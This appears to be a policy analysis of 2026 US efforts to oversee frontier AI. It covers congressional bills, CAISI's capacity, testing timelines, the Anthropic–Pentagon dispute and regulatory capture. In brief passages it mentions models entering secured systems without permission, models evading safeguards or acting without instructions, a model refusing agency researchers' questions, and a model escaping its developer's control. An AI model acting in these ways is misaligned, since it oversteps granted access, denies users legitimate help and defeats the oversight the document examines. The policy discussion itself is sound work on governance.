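| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican) | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, keep assessing safety | The development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
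| SAFE AI Act (Mark Warner, Democrat) | Have models tested and verified in a process led by NIST, CAISI's parent institute | Software meant to bypass safety controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat) | Keep a technical means of shutting their systems down | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders, independent; Greg Casar, Democrat) | Pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | The release of superintelligence |

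The FRONTIER Act has the best-developed bipartisan support, with 11 co-sponsors. Its emergency orders would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model before anyone outside the company uses it. But the secretary would first have to find that the danger was imminent, and the company would probably hold most of the evidence. The bill's audits and incident reports could help supply that evidence.

Its two main authors may now split over state law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. She would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would let California and New York demand more than Congress does,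 but it could lose the Republican votes that any version needs.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further, and its definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. One criterion is the ability to accelerate AI research, which developers already claim their current models have. Another is the ability to enter secured systems without permission, which models arguably showed in the incidents of 2026. A regulator could read the definition as covering models already on sale.

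Congress could also use the Pentagon's purchasing power to get information from AI companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with military AI contracts worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and whether the models had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report events such as stolen weights within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that it was material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information they had provided was still accurate.

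A company could avoid these duties by giving up the contracts. The largest developers may worry least about losing them, since the Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million each. The bill would also give the information to a customer that wants to deploy the models quickly, rather than to an independent safety regulator.

### Whether officials can use what they get

A government that obtains a model or logs still needs people who understand them. If CAISI spent its whole annual budget of $10 million on staff at the median pay of Anthropic's engineers (about $557,000), it could employ about 18 people. In practice it pays much less, which lets the budget cover more staff but makes experts harder to recruit.

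Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, accepted those terms in April 2026. He gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become CAISI's director. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with a developer, so a government that distrusts such people has few other candidates.

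CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Some thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money, while critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Outsiders could not check for this because CAISI no longer publishes its results.

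Cairncross, who had put the June order into effect, lost his job in November. The administration replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former corporate security executive, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Companies that had negotiated with the previous officials had to start again with new ones.

People who work with the NSA's classified benchmark need security clearances, which can take months to get and normally go only to citizens. This requirement excludes many AI researchers from the testing teams. It may also prevent a developer's engineers, who have to fix the model, from seeing exactly how it failed.

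Other agencies have also lost staff. In November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to hire over 400 more. Even if every hire were a net addition, the agency would still have several hundred fewer employees than in January 2025.

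Developers also release models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September, so a 30-day review would take a third to a half of the time between versions. If five companies each submitted a model every ten weeks, the government would receive 26 models a year and have about two under review at any time. CAISI's entire budget would come to about $385,000 per model.

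Agents take longer to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether the agent did something dangerous along the way, a tester has to read every step, and there is still no standard method for this.

### Whether early access comes in time

The case for early access is that it lets a government act before a dangerous model reaches the public. This works only if testers find the danger within the time allowed and somebody is willing and able to respond.

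The length of the review matters a lot for the first of these. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a particular flaw on each day of testing, and takes 20 days on average. Its chance of finding the flaw within t days is about 1 − e^(−t/20). That gives 99% for the 90 days in the draft executive order, 78% for the 30 days in the final one and 39% for ten days. Testers who get the model late, or without the tools that customers will attach to it, would do worse.

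OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government changing a model's release before it happened. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch at the administration's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but disliked letting the government pick his customers. Neither side published a test result that explained the delay. The request came about two weeks after the government had forced a rival to disable its best models, so OpenAI may have complied more out of fear of the same treatment than because of anything testers had found.

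The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence for early access. CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic, but the government acted only after the launch, and on a finding from another company. Officials acted quickly once they knew of the flaw, but they learned of it too late to prevent the release.

Government testing that depends on a company's consent works well for flaws the company wants to know about and can fix without losing much time. Such tests led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safety filters, and nobody had to block a release because the companies and the government testers wanted the same result. Consent is much less dependable when the right response is to delay a valuable product for months.

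Early warning also helps only if people can act on it. The June order was meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers got a powerful model. But in November, patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found caused outages at banks, airlines, technology companies and federal agencies. Those organisations knew about the flaws and still had trouble repairing them safely, so 30 days' notice may be too short even when the testers do their job well.

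The order does not address harm that a model causes before anyone plans to release it. The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and they were never going to get the prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

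## Why companies withhold trust from governments

Much government testing of AI models depends on the developer's consent, and a company can have reasons to refuse even when it has nothing to hide. Officials might leak its secrets to a rival or a foreign state. They might also punish it for speaking frankly, favour a competitor with better political connections, press it to allow military or surveillance uses that it considers unsafe, or take control of its models.

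Even a small chance of retaliation can keep a company quiet. Suppose a company gains 5 units of value from showing officials an unreleased model, because government testers find flaws it can fix, and loses 2 in staff time. If there is a 5% chance that officials will later use what they learn to do 100 units of damage, the total expected loss is 7 and the company refuses. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 4 and it agrees.

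### Leaks

American agencies have failed to protect sensitive information before. In January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything but couldn't rule out that they had seen the plans. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. Attackers used one in WannaCry, malicious software that forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NSA assesses the hacking abilities of AI models under Trump's June 2026 order.

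The risk of sharing information with a government depends on what its officials hold. Testers who only send questions to a model on the company's own servers can leak their results but not the model. A regulator that demands source code, as the European Commission can, holds more that could be leaked or stolen. Developers also suffer leaks and thefts, so withholding information from officials doesn't guarantee that it stays secret.

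### What the Pentagon demanded

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best evidence on the other fears. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivery.

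In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The government then acted quickly:

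- **27 February, 3:47 p.m.** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.
- **About an hour later.** Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** He formally designated the company under two statutes, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael that called it an unacceptable threat.
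- **4 March.** Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

In court, the Justice Department described a narrower ban that would still let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because each statute sends challenges to a different court.

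| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

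Lin found that the government acted to make an example of a critic. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government also changed its reasons, first warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, then arguing that the company might deliver a sabotaged update.

The D.C. Circuit majority did not think Anthropic was hostile. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority required only that the Department of War's fear of an unreliable model be reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the department's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion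 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on two episodes, one in which Claude refused questions from researchers at an agency and another in which Anthropic objected to a possible military operation.

Lin gave little weight to what appear to be the same episodes. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the department that the company did not object.

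PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative account, reports that on free speech, the Washington majority concluded Anthropic lost the work because it refused contract terms, not because it campaigned for AI safety. The two courts judged partly different acts. Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are harder to explain as a disagreement over one contract.

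The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, makes the best argument for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it may do, but it does not justify cutting Anthropic off from unrelated civilian business. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply its product is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the product was dangerous.

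The case is unfinished. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

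The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that it forbids weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described more restrictions than the two limits in Lin's findings.

### Which fears the dispute supports

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic clearly supports companies' fear that governments will pressure them over military use. The Pentagon is entitled to ask for any lawful use and to buy elsewhere if a company refuses, but Hegseth also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

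The evidence that governments punish candour is more mixed. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, and the government later cited a leaked memo in which Amodei had criticised the department to his own staff. But Anthropic also briefed senior officials on Mythos, a dangerous model, before giving any outsider access, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with the company. A developer could reasonably conclude that reporting a technical danger in private is much safer than arguing with officials in public.

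Trump's attack on a "radical left, woke company" suggests political favouritism, as does the treatment of OpenAI. Vincent reports that OpenAI was one of eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for. But they may be weaker. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and the strength of the limits depends heavily on who decides whether a use breaks the contract.

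Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic, which is the best argument against the fear of seizure. But in June the Commerce Department's export controls led the company to disable two models for nearly three weeks, before any court could rule on whether the order was lawful. Governments do need some power of this kind to protect the public from a model that its developer refuses to withdraw.

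### What other companies and their staff learned

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the law firm Willkie advised would-be contractors to weigh the business and reputational risks before beginning negotiations with the administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

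Rivals could learn from Anthropic's dispute with the government to accept the Pentagon's terms, or to negotiate limits without publicity. But thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in support of Anthropic, so competition didn't stop them from defending a rival.

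Anthropic survived, and its value rose. Lin thought this was because her preliminary injunction had suspended the measures within 17 days of the lawsuit. A smaller developer might not have had the money to sue, or customers willing to wait for a ruling.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal AI safety bill in Congress, after Politico obtained the text. The bill would let the government stop the release or internal use of a model, but only under strict conditions. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays Politico's report, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describes the procedure in more detail:

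1. There must be an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The Commerce Secretary must personally sign a case explaining how and when the harm could occur, and show that nothing less restrictive would prevent it.
3. The federal district court in Washington decides the case without deferring to the secretary's judgement.
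4. The order expires after 45 days, and the government has to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Keeping a model off the market for a year would take the original order and eight renewals. If the government had an independent 90% chance of winning each time, it would have a 39% chance of winning all nine. The real chance would be higher, because a judge who had already accepted the evidence would probably accept it again. But each renewal would still occupy experts who could be studying the model.

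The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. The draft also lists a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it doesn't remove that power, apparently because of a drafting mistake, and Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to remove it. As recently as June, Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

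Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave the company's reasons in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that a power to halt models is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit either state or federal regulation. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

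Critics reply that the bill protects Anthropic from the government better than it protects the public from AI. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as "imminent" under the bill. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the bill requires the judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, but not the danger of leaving the model running. Charlie Bullock of LawAI is more sympathetic. He calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, and notes that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the government's shutdown power if they expected a president to abuse it.

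Anthropic had good reason to expect abuse, but its bill may not prevent the kind it suffered in June. Business Today reports that under the bill, no other federal agency could halt a model on its own, which seems to rule out another order like the Commerce Department's. Cimino says the bill leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, officials could still bypass the judge by calling the problem one of national security, while a case based on safety would have to meet the strict test.

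Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend than giving one official the sole right to ask for it. A Commerce Secretary who favoured a company, or who wanted American developers to keep racing, could choose never to go to court. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, which would keep the protection against arbitrary orders without letting a single official block a justified one. The bill could also borrow from workplace safety law, which Cimino offers as a comparison and which lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing the employer's side.

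### Safeguards for information given to officials

Companies would have less to fear from being open with governments if the law restricted what officials could do with the information, though every such restriction has drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in public accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may use shared information only for safety | Enforcers have to gather the same evidence again | A company might report a violation to avoid punishment for it |
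| Testers work separately from enforcers and buyers | A warning has to pass through another office | Each office can blame the other for a failure |
| Officials who disclose secrets face penalties | They may need permission to warn other companies | The public can't judge the company or the officials |
| A court reviews orders | A dangerous model may stay in use until the hearing | The court may hear classified evidence in secret |

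The United States already limits the use of some shared information. Under a 2002 law, companies can tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and nobody can use a good-faith submission against them in a civil lawsuit without their written consent. A regulator can still act on the same facts if it obtains them independently. An AI law could include the same exception, so that a company couldn't escape a penalty just by reporting its own violation first.

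Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year. This deters leaks, but an official who learns from a test that a company's next model is weak could still steer a contract to a rival without disclosing anything.

Separating the testers from the regulators would help more with that problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, left the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's own regulators. It can't punish anyone, but it also can't require changes, and regulators have sometimes taken years to follow its recommendations.

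American AI testing has no such separation. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which buys AI and blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would combine these roles further by requiring military contractors to report their models' failures to the Pentagon. A developer negotiating limits on military use would be giving its customer evidence that its model is unreliable. An independent testing agency could instead tell the buyer whether a model met agreed standards and keep the detailed results to itself.

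Judicial review works better against long-lasting measures than short ones. Judge Lin quickly suspended the measures before her, but the Washington court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation and took 200 days to decide the case. A workable compromise would let officials halt a model immediately for a week or two, require a hearing before the order expires, and forbid them to repeat it without new evidence. An unjustified order would still cost the company some sales, but a week's delay in stopping a dangerous model could do the public far more harm.

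### When the regulator is too close

Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that they generally do. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up partly because of that conflict. The Federal Aviation Administration later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

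The evidence from banking is more systematic, because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of the same American banks. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. They attributed part of the difference to state officials' concern for the local economy. This is a reason to be cautious about leaving AI safety entirely to California, where several of the largest developers are based. Two regulators with separate powers are also harder to capture than one. Still, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, so a state isn't necessarily lenient with a local company.

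Anthropic's draft bill also risks capture. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to prevent this.

Opponents of regulation also use the word "capture", but to mean rules that burden newcomers. A draft executive order from November 2025 blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. The charge is weak against SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, but would be stronger against a law that required every start-up to hire an auditor.

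Confidentiality makes regulatory capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't see when a regulator has ignored a bad result. One remedy is to delay publication instead of preventing it. Test results lose much of their commercial value within months, as frontier models go out of date. The testing agency could therefore be required to publish them after six months, with any dangerous details removed. Until then, an inspector general or a congressional committee could read the full results and check what officials did about them.
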